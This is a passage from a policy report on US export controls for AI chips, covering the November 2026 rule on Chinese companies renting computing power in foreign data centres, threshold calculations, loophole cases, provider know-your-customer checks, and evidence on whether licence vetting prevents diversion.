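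In the second case, in Jakarta, a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by PC Gamer traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips from Aivres, the former Californian arm of Inspur, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. Indosat bought 32 racks of 72 chips for about $100 million, and INF Tech, a Shanghai company that develops AI for finance and science, rented them. No Chinese company owned the chips, and INF Tech denied doing military research. The public account does not show that the sale or the rental broke the rules at the time.

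The largest arrangement was still a plan when the same newspaper reported it in March 2026. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, intended to use about 500 Blackwell systems, or 36,000 chips, in Malaysia through a Southeast Asian company called Aolani Cloud. This single tenant would be using 36 times as many chips as Selasih ordered.

These are newspaper investigations, not court findings, and they are a poor guide to how common such rentals are because reporters pursue the large and odd ones. They show that Chinese companies could get access to thousands of restricted chips without importing any. The Malaysian company with three local directors also shows that an operator may learn little from a tenant's name.

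### What the November rule controls

The rule of 19 November 2026 adds § 744.24 to the EAR, which controls the movement of chips according to who will use them remotely. It does not treat a login from Beijing as an export. According to Morrison Foerster, a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer (in-country) advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. Significant means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing but not abandoned it.

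The control still depends on a shipment or transfer, so it probably does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. BIS refers to data centres "wherever located", but chips that an American operator buys from an American supplier never leave the country, and an in-country transfer under the EAR must take place within a foreign country.

Abroad, the control applies for as long as the chips run. If an operator takes on Chinese tenants after delivery and passes the threshold, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence from the data centre's owner or operator, or from any "other party making the transfer", whether or not the current holder took part in the original sale. This improves on the January 2026 certifications, which covered only the remote users a consignee intended to have when the exporter applied.

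Putting the chips inside a foreign product does not avoid the controls either. Under the *de minimis* rule, the EAR normally exempt a foreign-made item if its share of controlled American content is small enough. Morrison Foerster explains that a company that knows of a prohibited end use can't rely on this rule for the chips covered here, so a Taiwanese server containing NVIDIA chips remains controlled.

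Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a retailer or social media company shows each user, are exempt because BIS judges that they do not pose the same threat.

Operators that already had Chinese tenants above the threshold got 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Officials also have 90 days to deal with an application, not counting pauses, so even an operator that applied on the first day could miss the deadline through no fault of its own.

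BIS reviews these applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial for shipping chips to a Chinese-owned data centre outside China. A Beijing company that wants to use 5,000 H200s in Malaysia now has a better chance of getting them if it rents them from a Malaysian operator than if it buys them for a subsidiary.

The same rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. News reports often treat the two requirements as one, although they work differently.

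| | Licence for the five countries | Remote-access control |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The five named countries | Data centres anywhere abroad |
| Chinese tenants | Need not be present | Must receive more than 12 million TPP |
| What the exporter knows | Makes no difference | Decides whether it needs a licence |
| Buyers with an American parent | Exempt if the exporter reports monthly | Covered |
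| Recommender systems | Covered | Exempt |

An American-owned data centre in Johor can therefore receive H200s without the Malaysian licence but still need a licence for its Chinese tenants. For Selasih, the requirements overlap. Officials will see its application before the chips arrive, regardless of who its tenants are, and Selasih must monitor the threshold afterwards.

### How much computing 12 million TPP allows

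An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

An operator can rent 757 H200s to a Chinese company without passing the threshold, and 758 exceed it. Newer hardware reaches the limit much sooner. NVIDIA now sells its leading chips in racks of 72. For the GB300 rack it lists 1,080,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second, or 15,000 trillion for each chip:

15,000 × 4 = 60,000 TPP per chip

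60,000 × 72 = 4,320,000 TPP per rack

Two of these racks stay under the threshold and three exceed it.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Smallest number above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| Server with eight H200s | 126,656 | 95 |
| GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,880,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 chips) | 4,320,000 | 3 |
| Vera Rubin rack (72 chips) | 10,080,000 | 2 |

Vera Rubin is the generation after Blackwell. The table uses NVIDIA's stated speed for training with 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA gives a higher speed for running finished models, and if that figure counted, a single rack would come to 14.4 million TPP and exceed the threshold.

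All three arrangements that The Wall Street Journal described would need a licence today. On the figures above, INF Tech's 32 racks total about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold. ByteDance's planned systems total 120 times the threshold if they are the same kind of rack.

A tenant that stays just below the limit can still adapt a very large model that somebody else has trained. At 40% utilisation, 757 H200s perform 10²⁴ operations, which is enough for this, in about 39 days. They take about 387 days to perform 10²⁵, which is too slow for a company trying to keep up with the leading developers. The threshold also does not limit how long the tenant keeps the chips.

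It is less clear whether the limit applies to each Chinese tenant or to all of them combined. BIS's background explanation refers to computing power for "an entity" with Chinese headquarters, whereas Morrison Foerster describe a threshold for what a data centre provides to "companies". Suppose Selasih rents 500 H200s to each of two unrelated Beijing clients. Each has 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit, but their combined 15.8 million is over it. A limit on each tenant would let a data centre fill up with medium-sized Chinese clients, while a combined limit could force Selasih to turn away the second client because of what the first had rented. Morrison Foerster advise companies to comment on these mechanics.

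### Four awkward tenants

A Beijing company rents 700 H200s from Selasih in Johor and 700 from an unrelated operator in Jakarta. Together the chips provide 22.2 million TPP, but neither operator supplies more than 11.1 million. The rule combines the TPP of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two halls that Selasih runs as one system would clearly count together, but sites run by competitors whose only connection is a shared client probably would not.

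The tenant could connect the two sites itself by installing software that spreads one training run over both. BIS could then argue that digital links join them. But the operators did not build the links and may not know of them, and § 744.24 does not require a licence without knowledge. A tenant that runs separate experiments at each site, or serves users in two cities, does not need the connection.

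Selasih rents all 1,000 chips to a reseller, a cloud company in Singapore, which sublets 800 of them to a client in Shenzhen. BIS's wording is firmer here. It covers "direct or indirect access", so the rule still applies when there is a middleman, and 800 H200s come to 12.7 million TPP. If Selasih knows about the client, or is aware that it very probably exists, someone needs a licence.

It is harder to say whether the reseller must apply if Selasih knows nothing. The reseller has the knowledge but no chips. It might count as the "other party making the transfer" because its contract changed who uses the chips, but it would be unusual to treat a company that has never held the goods as transferring them. In any case, Selasih should require the reseller to disclose its own clients, because an operator that rents out its whole data centre without ever asking who uses it comes close to wilful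 avoidance.

A games company in Singapore rents 900 H200s (14.2 million TPP) from Selasih, and a Shenzhen group then buys 60% of the company's shares. The tenant keeps its name, staff and work, but its ultimate parent is now in China. BIS requires a licence when a data centre "starts providing" large amounts of computing to such a company. That wording fits this case, so Selasih should assume it needs a licence.

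A lawyer for Selasih could reply that nothing has been transferred, because the same company uses the same chips for the same purpose. BIS's explanation suggests otherwise, and few operators would want to test the argument in court. A more practical problem is that Selasih may not learn of the sale until months later. It could require tenants to give notice of any change of control, but a tenant that expects to lose its chips has little reason to comply.

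A Chinese online retailer rents 3,000 H200s in Thailand to choose which products to show its customers, a use exempt from § 744.24. Demand falls at night, so from midnight to six the retailer uses the same chips to train a chatbot. Chatbot training is a controlled use, and switching to it from an exempt use triggers the rule.

The result depends on whether BIS counts the computing power in use during training or averages it over the day. While the chatbot is training, the retailer is using 47.5 million TPP. Averaged over the day, six hours on 3,000 chips equal 750 chips working full time, or 11.9 million TPP, which is just under the threshold. The higher figure is the more natural reading because TPP measures speed, not accumulated work, but averaging would not be unreasonable.

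The label "recommender" is also imprecise. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai and colleagues at Meta, 2024) describes recommenders with up to 1.5 trillion parameters, built in much the same way as language models. An outside observer might struggle to tell which of the two a cluster was training.

### What a provider can find out

Under this rule, two operators with the same tenants could reach opposite conclusions, depending on what each had learned about them. Banks have worked for decades under "know your customer" (KYC) rules, which require them to verify who their clients are and report suspicious behaviour. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that cloud companies do the same for their largest AI customers. They called for a threshold that officials would adjust over time, clear duties to keep records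 and report high-risk customers, and enough government staff to run the scheme.

The operator first checks who the tenant is, and can collect registration papers, the names of directors and a chart of owners up to the ultimate parent. This check has the same weaknesses as any ownership check, and a tenant can register a new company more cheaply than it can build a data centre.

Payment is harder to disguise, as in the Operation Gatekeeper case, and monthly payments give the operator repeated chances to see where the money comes from. The operator can also ask who guarantees the contract, who signs in as administrator and where the support calls come from. None of this proves who controls the tenant, since a private network can hide a location and a genuine start-up may also have a foreign backer. But a tenant has to keep these details consistent for as long as it rents.

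A cloud provider knows exactly how much computing each customer uses because it bills for it. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues argue that providers can determine both the amount of computing and the type of work from information they mostly already have, without opening the customer's files.

In a large training run, hundreds or thousands of chips work in step for days or weeks, exchange data constantly and pause together to save their progress. Chips serving a finished model to users work in smaller groups, and their load rises and falls with the time of day. An operator can see much of the difference in its power meters and network traffic. A tenant can make a training run harder to recognise by splitting up the job or adding pointless work, but it then gets less training for its money.

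The pattern does not show what the training is for. A weapons laboratory and a hospital can produce similar curves on a power meter, and the operator would have to read the data or the code to tell them apart. Most customers forbid that by contract, and encryption can make it impossible. Recent NVIDIA data-centre chips support confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data encrypted outside the protected part of the chip so that the operator can't read it. It doesn't hide the number of chips or the electricity they use.

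Privacy and anti-sanctions laws may limit the identity checks. Discussing the suspended Affiliates Rule, Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) warned that European data protection law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit companies from obtaining the ownership data that BIS wants. Section 744.24 calls for similar data about tenants. An operator that cannot lawfully get it can still refuse the customer, so the conflict may harm honest Chinese-linked tenants more than it hinders BIS.

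This evidence suits some parts of the November rule much better than others. An operator can count TPP with near certainty and can often recognise training, but it will have more trouble finding a tenant's ultimate parent if the tenant hides it. The type of work matters under the rule mainly when a tenant claims to run a recommender. BIS is worried about the purpose of the work, but the rule's test does not consider it. Leaving purpose out makes the rule workable, but the rule then treats a Chinese cancer-research company and a Chinese defence contractor alike until someone reviews their licence applications.

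### Were the earlier rentals lawful?

BIS had to decide what to do about data centres that were already full of Chinese tenants before the rule existed. Morrison Foerster write that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of such earlier deployments. If the original exports were unlawful, the EAR's ban on knowingly servicing, financing or buying the chips could cover whole data centres.

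The 2009 and 2014 opinions support the operators. BIS had told the public that cloud computing was not subject to the EAR, and Congress was considering a bill on the premise that the law did not cover remote access. An operator that relied on both can fairly say that it followed what the government had told it. It is also hard to see why BIS needed a new section if the old rules already covered these rentals.

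BIS can answer that the opinions were about the service and did not excuse the shipment. It describes the existing headquarters test as covering chips exported "for" Chinese companies. If a supplier sends 2,000 chips to a data centre built for one Beijing tenant, to that tenant's specifications and with its money, BIS could argue that the tenant was the real end user from the start. The argument is weaker when a data centre serves many clients. For example, a Malaysian cloud company with 200 clients, a dozen of them Chinese, did not receive its chips "for" any one of them.

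In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the headquarters test had remained in force. Beijing criticised the guidance, but *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that lawyers saw it more as a clarification than a new restriction. According to Hogan Lovells, BIS also said that, "until further notice", data centres holding chips without a valid licence did not have to stop using them.

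Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* adds that this reprieve was for "bona fide" operators that otherwise complied with the EAR, and that BIS pointed companies to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations. BIS would be unlikely to have mentioned disclosure if it were sure the old shipments were lawful. But the reprieve is not an admission that they were unlawful, and the answer probably varies by case.

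The 90-day provision avoids some of this dispute. BIS threatens to restrict future exports to operators that continue without a licence, so it can put pressure on them without first proving that their old chips arrived illegally. The threat will matter most to operators that plan to expand.

### Objections, and an argument for renting

The operators' most immediate complaint is about procedure. BIS issued the 132-page rule without first giving notice or inviting comments, relying on its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Comments close on 19 January 2027, 29 days before existing services need their licences. Even if BIS accepts every suggestion about linked data centres, operators must decide how to count their tenants before they can rely on an answer.

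The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will administer the rule but, unusually, says it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticised the H200 approvals, called this unprecedented and took it to mean that Commerce had resisted publication until the White House forced it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly accused Commerce of delay. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If McGuire is right, BIS will be interpreting the unclear terms of a rule that its own department resisted publishing.

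Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, predicted heavier compliance duties for cloud and data centre operators in Southeast Asia three months before the rule appeared. Some local operators face a further burden because they built their businesses around Chinese demand, and under case-by-case review they cannot tell a lender how many of those tenants they can keep.

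Host governments have said little so far. Singapore is reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Any of the five could object that Washington is regulating a contract between a local company and its foreign client, on local soil, and threatening trade measures against governments that tolerate evasion. Washington replies that the chips remain subject to the EAR wherever they go, and that a country that wants them accepts the conditions. Even if Malaysia dislikes that answer, it has nowhere else to buy comparable chips in quantity.

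In Congress, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a step against loopholes that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). Jensen Huang, by contrast, had lobbied Trump to keep controls loose, arguing that American companies push back Chinese rivals when they compete abroad. Both could be right, because a rule can cut off tenants who were evading the controls and also send some of them to Chinese suppliers.

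Egan and Heim suggest that renting may instead be the safer way to supply a doubtful customer. A chip cannot be recalled once it is in Shenzhen, but an operator can suspend a tenant within minutes, limit how much computing it gets and keep records of its work. On this view, BIS should prefer a Chinese company renting chips in Johor to one owning them in Chengdu. BIS gave this little weight in its 2026 policy. By May it had approved shipping 879,868 chips to China itself, and in November it began to require a licence for renting out 758 chips.

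The argument is good for the hardware. It is weaker for anything the tenant has already made, because the operator can cut off access but cannot recover a trained model. It also assumes that the operator wants to know about its tenants and will act on what it learns. An operator that earns most of its income from one Chinese client may not.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce a firmer basis for controlling remote access. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in 2025, telling colleagues that physical export controls did not stop China from using American technology "through the cloud". The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November. The defence bill that negotiators released in December includes three other bills on chip exports, and press reports do not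 list Lawler's as included.

The Act would add remote access to the activities that Commerce can regulate under the Export Control Reform Act, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS could then license the service itself, without needing a shipment or a change of use as the basis for a condition. This would matter for chips in Virginia, and for chips abroad whose Chinese tenants have not changed since the rule took effect. It would also weaken the objection that BIS has stretched a law about goods to cover a service.

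Congress would be giving Commerce the power, but Commerce would still have to write the rules, including where to put the threshold, how to combine sites and how an operator should find a tenant's real parent.

### Renting chips and using a finished model

Most people who use AI over the internet do so through a service such as ChatGPT, not by renting chips. A model that the provider has already trained answers their questions on the provider's chips. The provider chooses the model, keeps the weights and can refuse a request. A tenant that rents the chips decides what runs on them, and can train a new model, remove the safeguards from an existing one or run a simulation unrelated to AI.

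BIS has long treated hosted software leniently. According to Wiley, BIS considered that no export took place when a company let foreigners use software on an American server, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A chat service fits that description fairly well. Some providers restrict access more than the law requires. In September 2025 Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies from its services, wherever they operate, in effect imposing an ownership test by contract.

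Section 744.24 is harder to apply to a service of this kind abroad. BIS says it wants to prevent access to computing power for "training or running" advanced models, and a Chinese company that sends millions of requests a day to a model in Singapore is causing a model to run. But that customer has no fixed set of chips. Its requests share the hardware with everyone else's, so its TPP would rise and fall by the second, and the operator would need a way to average it, which a lease for 500 chips does not require.

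A service that mostly runs the customer's own model is closer to a lease. If a Shanghai company uploads its weights to a provider in Singapore, which reserves 800 H200s to run them, the company controls the model and the provider supplies the chips, whatever the arrangement is called on the invoice. The phrase "direct or indirect access" seems broad enough to cover this arrangement. A company that only buys answers from somebody else's model has much less control, but it can still use those answers to train a cheaper model through distillation. It might train that model on Chinese chips or on 757 rented H200s.

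## Testing whether vetting predicts later use

Licences, inspections and tenant checks all depend on officials being able to tell in advance which customers will divert chips. This can be tested by checking whether vetted customers whom officials judged low-risk divert chips less often than those they judged high-risk.

No published study appears to have linked customers' vetting ratings to what they later did with AI chips. Relevant figures come from government checks on other goods, audits, a small programme for trusted companies in China, and estimates of smuggling, but none were collected to test whether vetting predicts later use.

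### What a proper test would need

For each approved customer, a researcher would want the risk rating officials gave it before approval, the number of chips it received, and the findings of an inspector who visited later without knowing the rating. The researcher could then compare the share of low-risk customers that diverted chips with the share of high-risk customers that did.

This data cannot show whether refused applicants would have diverted chips, because a company that BIS turns down gets none under the licence. If BIS refused every high-risk applicant, there would be no high-risk customers to compare with the low-risk ones. Banks have the same trouble judging how well they screen borrowers, because they cannot observe whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

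Some officials are stricter than others, which offers a partial way to learn how refused applicants would have behaved. If BIS assigned similar files at random to two officials, and one approved 60% of applicants and the other 80%, the extra customers the lenient official approved would show how borderline applicants behave. But several departments review each chip application, so one official's strictness may make little difference. Applicants that every official refuses would still be missing from the data.

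Uneven inspection can make a useless rating look good. Suppose officials approve 1,000 customers rated low-risk and 1,000 rated high-risk, and 50 in each group divert chips, so the rating predicts nothing. If officers visit 10% of the low-risk customers and 50% of the high-risk ones, they will on average catch 5 diverters in the low-risk group and 25 in the high-risk group. A good rating can also look bad if high-risk customers get stricter licence conditions and behave better because of them.

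A study would also need many customers. If 2% of low-risk and 10% of high-risk customers divert chips, the study would need about 135 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. That assumes inspectors catch every diverter. If they catch only a quarter, the observed rates fall to 0.5% and 2.5%, and the study needs about 575 customers in each group. BIS has approved only about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s, and NVIDIA has since stopped supplying them, so these companies have had little chance to divert any chips.

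Evidence of diversion also arrives late. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on controlling chips through mobile networks, describes charges that prosecutors brought in August 2025 over exports that allegedly began in October 2022. In that case and others, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers Russia and Belarus, BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case. At that pace, nobody could fully check 2026 approvals against later use before about 2030.

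### How much vetting can achieve

The effect of vetting depends on what share of applicants would divert their chips. In an invented example, 1,000 companies apply and 5% of them would do so. Vetting stops 60% of these diverters, but also 20% of the honest applicants.

| | Diverters | Honest companies | Diverters' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 50 | 950 | 5.0% |
| Refused | 30 | 190 | 13.6% |
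| Approved | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |

Vetting has roughly halved the share of diverters, and it is easiest to see why in terms of odds:

odds after vetting = odds before × (share of diverters that pass ÷ share of honest companies that pass)

Here 40% of diverters and 80% of honest companies pass, so passing vetting halves the odds that a company is a diverter (0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5). If vetting stopped 60% of both groups, it would turn away far more companies, but diverters would still make up 5% of those approved. This is another reason a low approval rate is poor evidence of careful vetting.

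Customers do not all order the same amount, and a company that buys for the black market has reason to order as much as it can. If each diverter orders ten times as many chips as an honest company, diverters' share of the approved chips is:

(20 × 10) ÷ (20 × 10 + 760) = 200 ÷ 960 ≈ 21%

So about a fifth of the approved chips go to diverters, even though more than 97% of approved customers are honest. The vetting still does some good, because without it diverters would receive 500 units instead of 200 and hold about 34% of all the chips.

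In NVIDIA and AMD's applications for China, the diversion rating was "low" for everyone. If officials relied only on such a rating, they would approve all 1,000 companies, and diverters would still make up 5% of customers and have 34% of the chips.

When there are few customers, a clean record is only weak evidence that vetting works. The chance that 24 approved companies include no diverter is 0.974²⁴, or about 54%, if vetting works as well as in the example, and 0.95²⁴, or about 29%, if it does not work at all. So even if inspectors could be sure that none of the approved Chinese buyers had diverted any chips, that result would be less than twice as likely with working vetting as with useless vetting.

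### What official checks have found

Government checks are the best evidence available, because an official has at least tried to visit the customer, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes little about the results. In a report to Congress, BIS said that export controls had kept sensitive goods from being diverted to parties of concern in fiscal 2025. The report's main text gives the number of end-use checks, 1,840, but not how many had unfavorable results.

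The inspector general's Russia audit fills part of this gap. The auditors counted 676 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 that BIS had recorded as mainly concerning Russia or Belarus.

| Fiscal year | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 (82%) | 2 (1%) | 29 (17%) | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 (80%) | 36 (7%) | 65 (13%) | 502 |
| Both years | 544 (80%) | 38 (6%) | 94 (14%) | 676 |

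BIS replied that almost 20% of the checks had a result other than favourable, and that this demonstrated their effectiveness. The figure is evidence that the checks found buyers of concern, but we can't tell from it how well licensing officers had judged those buyers, because BIS checks both licensed and unlicensed exports and its published results combine the two. BIS was refusing licences to send high-risk goods to Russia, so its specialists looked mainly for shipments to other countries that someone might forward to Russia.

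The specialists also chose their targets in different ways. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back up to five years. Most of the specialists the auditors interviewed did not know or use the main targeting guidelines, and none carried out a risk assessment. The rise in unfavourable results from 1% to 7% could therefore mean that more buyers were diverting goods, that the specialists got better at choosing whom to check, or that they chose differently.

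Some of the ratings are hard to verify. The auditors examined 157 checks and found that 111 lacked supporting records in BIS's system. The specialists later produced more documents for 79 of these, but they could find none for seven, not even the officer's trip report. A researcher who scored vetting against these results would be comparing one uncertain judgement with another. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General concluded that BIS had "no real ability to measure" how much the checks improved compliance.

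The State Department's Blue Lantern is a similar programme for weapons. It closed more than 350 cases in fiscal 2025, and 27% were unfavourable, down from more than a third the year before, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. State chose which cases to check, often because a name had matched its watch list, so these percentages probably overstate the rate among arms buyers in general.

An unfavourable result often means that State could not get the information it wanted. The most common cause in 2025 was a refusal to cooperate, which accounted for 55 cases. Officials could not confirm an order or its receipt in 20 cases, and could not confirm that the foreign company existed in nine. The regional figures are also erratic. In South and Central Asia, the unfavourable rate rose from 16.7% to 50% in a year. But the region accounted for only 4% of the checks State began in 2025, or about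 16, so a handful of bad results would explain the jump.

Blue Lantern also combines checks before a licence with checks after delivery. If an official finds before approval that a buyer is unreliable and State refuses the licence, the refusal is itself a vetting decision, so it doesn't show how well vetting predicts later use. But State may be better placed than BIS to test this. Its watch list has about 295,000 entries, and in 2025 officials reviewed 173,514 possible matches between the list and the names on applications. State could approve some of the matched companies after review, check random samples of matched and unmatched companies after delivery, and compare the results.

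Official counts of violations are less useful than counts of checks, because an agency can leave an incident undecided. The State Department must report certain violations by foreign partners that receive American weapons, and it has reported three to Congress since 2019. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) found that the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents that could be violations. Many of these may turn out to be innocent or minor. But GAO also found that State could not show it had decided whether most of the known incidents met the legal test for reporting, so the three reported violations are very weak evidence of how reliable the recipients are.

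### Trusted companies in China since 2007

The validated end user programme should have been a good test of vetting. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) examined a few companies closely, named them publicly and kept the right to review their sites. BIS (2025) dates the programme to a rule of June 2007, more than 19 years ago.

BIS approved the first five companies in October 2007. Three months later, the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *In China We Trust?* (2008) argued that two of them did not meet the programme's own criteria. One, the chipmaker HHNEC, belonged indirectly to China Electronics Corporation, a state group that also made military equipment. The US government had punished another of the group's subsidiaries in 2006 over sales to Iran or Syria. The other company, BHA, made aircraft parts and was partly owned by AVIC I, a state manufacturer of fighters and bombers.

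The Wisconsin Project criticized the selection of the two companies because of who owned them and what their affiliates had done. It predicted that the parent companies might pass American goods to their military units, but it did not claim that either selected company had diverted anything. BHA's other owners were the American companies Boeing and Hexcel. The Wisconsin Project counted their past export penalties against BHA, though both companies also had a great deal to lose if BHA misused American goods.

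The Wisconsin Project also suggested that the companies may have been chosen to reduce paperwork, since the first five had accounted for 18% of the exports that BIS licensed to China in 2006. A large volume of past trade can be a sign of reliability, but only if somebody has checked where the earlier goods went.

The programme's other weakness was inspection. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) found that Commerce had no specific agreement with China on visiting validated companies and no finished procedures for the visits. GAO recommended suspending the programme in China until both were in place. Commerce disagreed, saying it could use its general 2004 understanding on end-use visits. There was also very little to inspect, because by June 2008 only one of the three companies approved for chipmaking equipment had received any under the programme.

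In December 2008 The Washington Times (2008) reported that BIS had drafted a rule to suspend the programme. Instead, BIS announced in January 2009 that the two governments had agreed on procedures and that the programme was fully in operation. BIS does not appear to have published the results of the site reviews that followed, and outsiders would need those results to judge whether the Wisconsin Project's prediction came true.

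The removals of 2025 do not help much either, because BIS did not accuse any of the three chip businesses of diversion. Two of them, Samsung and SK Hynix, had come to rely on the programme for a reason unrelated to their record. After the controls of October 2022, BIS gave them temporary permission to keep supplying their Chinese plants, and a year later it extended this permission by updating their validated status (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A researcher who counted removals as failures of vetting would therefore wrongly include all three. Counting every company still on the list as a success would also require assuming that someone had checked for diversion.

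The Chinese AI company DeepSeek is the opposite case, a customer whose record looked clean. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) wrote that there was no public indication that DeepSeek was a military contractor when NVIDIA gave it technical support, and that NVIDIA treated it as an ordinary commercial partner. The committee says DeepSeek's true nature became clear only later, citing a report based on Chinese military procurement records. If the committee is right, a careful reviewer using public records would have wrongly rated DeepSeek low-risk. But the committee picked this case because it looked like a failure. A collection of such letters would give no error rate, because it would leave out the companies that looked harmless and were.

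### Estimates of smuggled chips

Estimates of AI chip smuggling count chips, not approved customers. CNAS, a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among listings that gave the seller's stock, those for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for loose cards about 400. From this, CNAS (2025) estimated that about 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024, but it called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". A seller can exaggerate its stock, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

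In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated chip diversion in two ways. For the diversion method, it added up publicly alleged cases, then lowered the total to account for allegations that might be false and raised it to account for undetected cases. For the resale method, it multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sold. The diversion method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the resale method gave about 700,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. An H200 also counts as one because it has the same computing power.

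| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, both methods combined | To the end of 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The overlap among the three estimates is weaker confirmation than it seems. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, projected forward from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch took much of its resale method from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers or how much each one sold, the error would affect all three estimates.

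Epoch's diversion figure depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. The alleged cases it lists total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If all the allegations were true and investigators had detected 80% of the smuggling, the true total would be about 350,000. If they had detected 25%, it would be about 1.1 million. Epoch's median estimate of the detection rate is 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

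Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the list: the Super Micro prosecution, at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, at about 111,000. Reporters found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, but NVIDIA had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch counts the other 50,000 as possibly diverted. If Megaspeed's denial and Jensen Huang's later count are right, the list's total falls to about 171,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's model allows for this by letting the Megaspeed figure fall as low as zero.

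New cases can also raise the total. On 1 October 2026, five months after Epoch published its list, the authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, according to *5G CATS*. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user paperwork.

Trade statistics provide a check that does not rely on sellers or prosecutors. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap, because a smuggler has to deceive Malaysian customs but may have no reason to hide the goods from Chinese customs. Differences in how the two countries record goods in transit could explain some of the gap, and the figures cover all servers, not only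 those with controlled chips.

Even a precise total of smuggled chips would not show whether vetting works. Megaspeed bought most of its chips without government approval, so its case is better evidence of what happens without official vetting than of how well officials vet. Epoch does not sort its cases by whether a government had approved the buyer. The estimates also leave out Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. To calculate a diversion rate, a researcher would need to know how many of the smuggled chips came from approved customers and how many chips all approved customers had received.

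### Deterrence and liability

Supporters can reply that outcome data on approved customers would miss much of vetting's value. Some diverters never apply because they do not want to hand over their customer lists, name their owners or promise to admit inspectors, so they do not appear in records of approvals or refusals.

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 applicants are diverters, and that another 50 diverters did not apply but would have bought chips if no approval had been necessary. Vetting lets 20 diverters through, so it keeps out 80% of the 100 who wanted chips, but a study of the applicants alone would show it stopping only 60%.

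This is a serious point, but a deterred applicant may instead buy through a company that needs no licence, pay a smuggler or rent chips abroad. Deterrence reduces diversion only if these routes are harder, more expensive or slower. The licence requirement may also deter honest companies that cannot afford the paperwork, and they would be missing from the data too.

Researchers could test whether vetting deters diverters by studying what happens after a licence requirement begins, such as the new one for Malaysia and four other countries. If it does, orders from newly formed companies in those countries should fall, and the gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures should narrow. Researchers would also have to watch neighbouring countries, in case the trade had moved there. It would be hard to separate the effect of the licences from the effects of the recent prosecutions and NVIDIA's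 own halt to shipments in the region.

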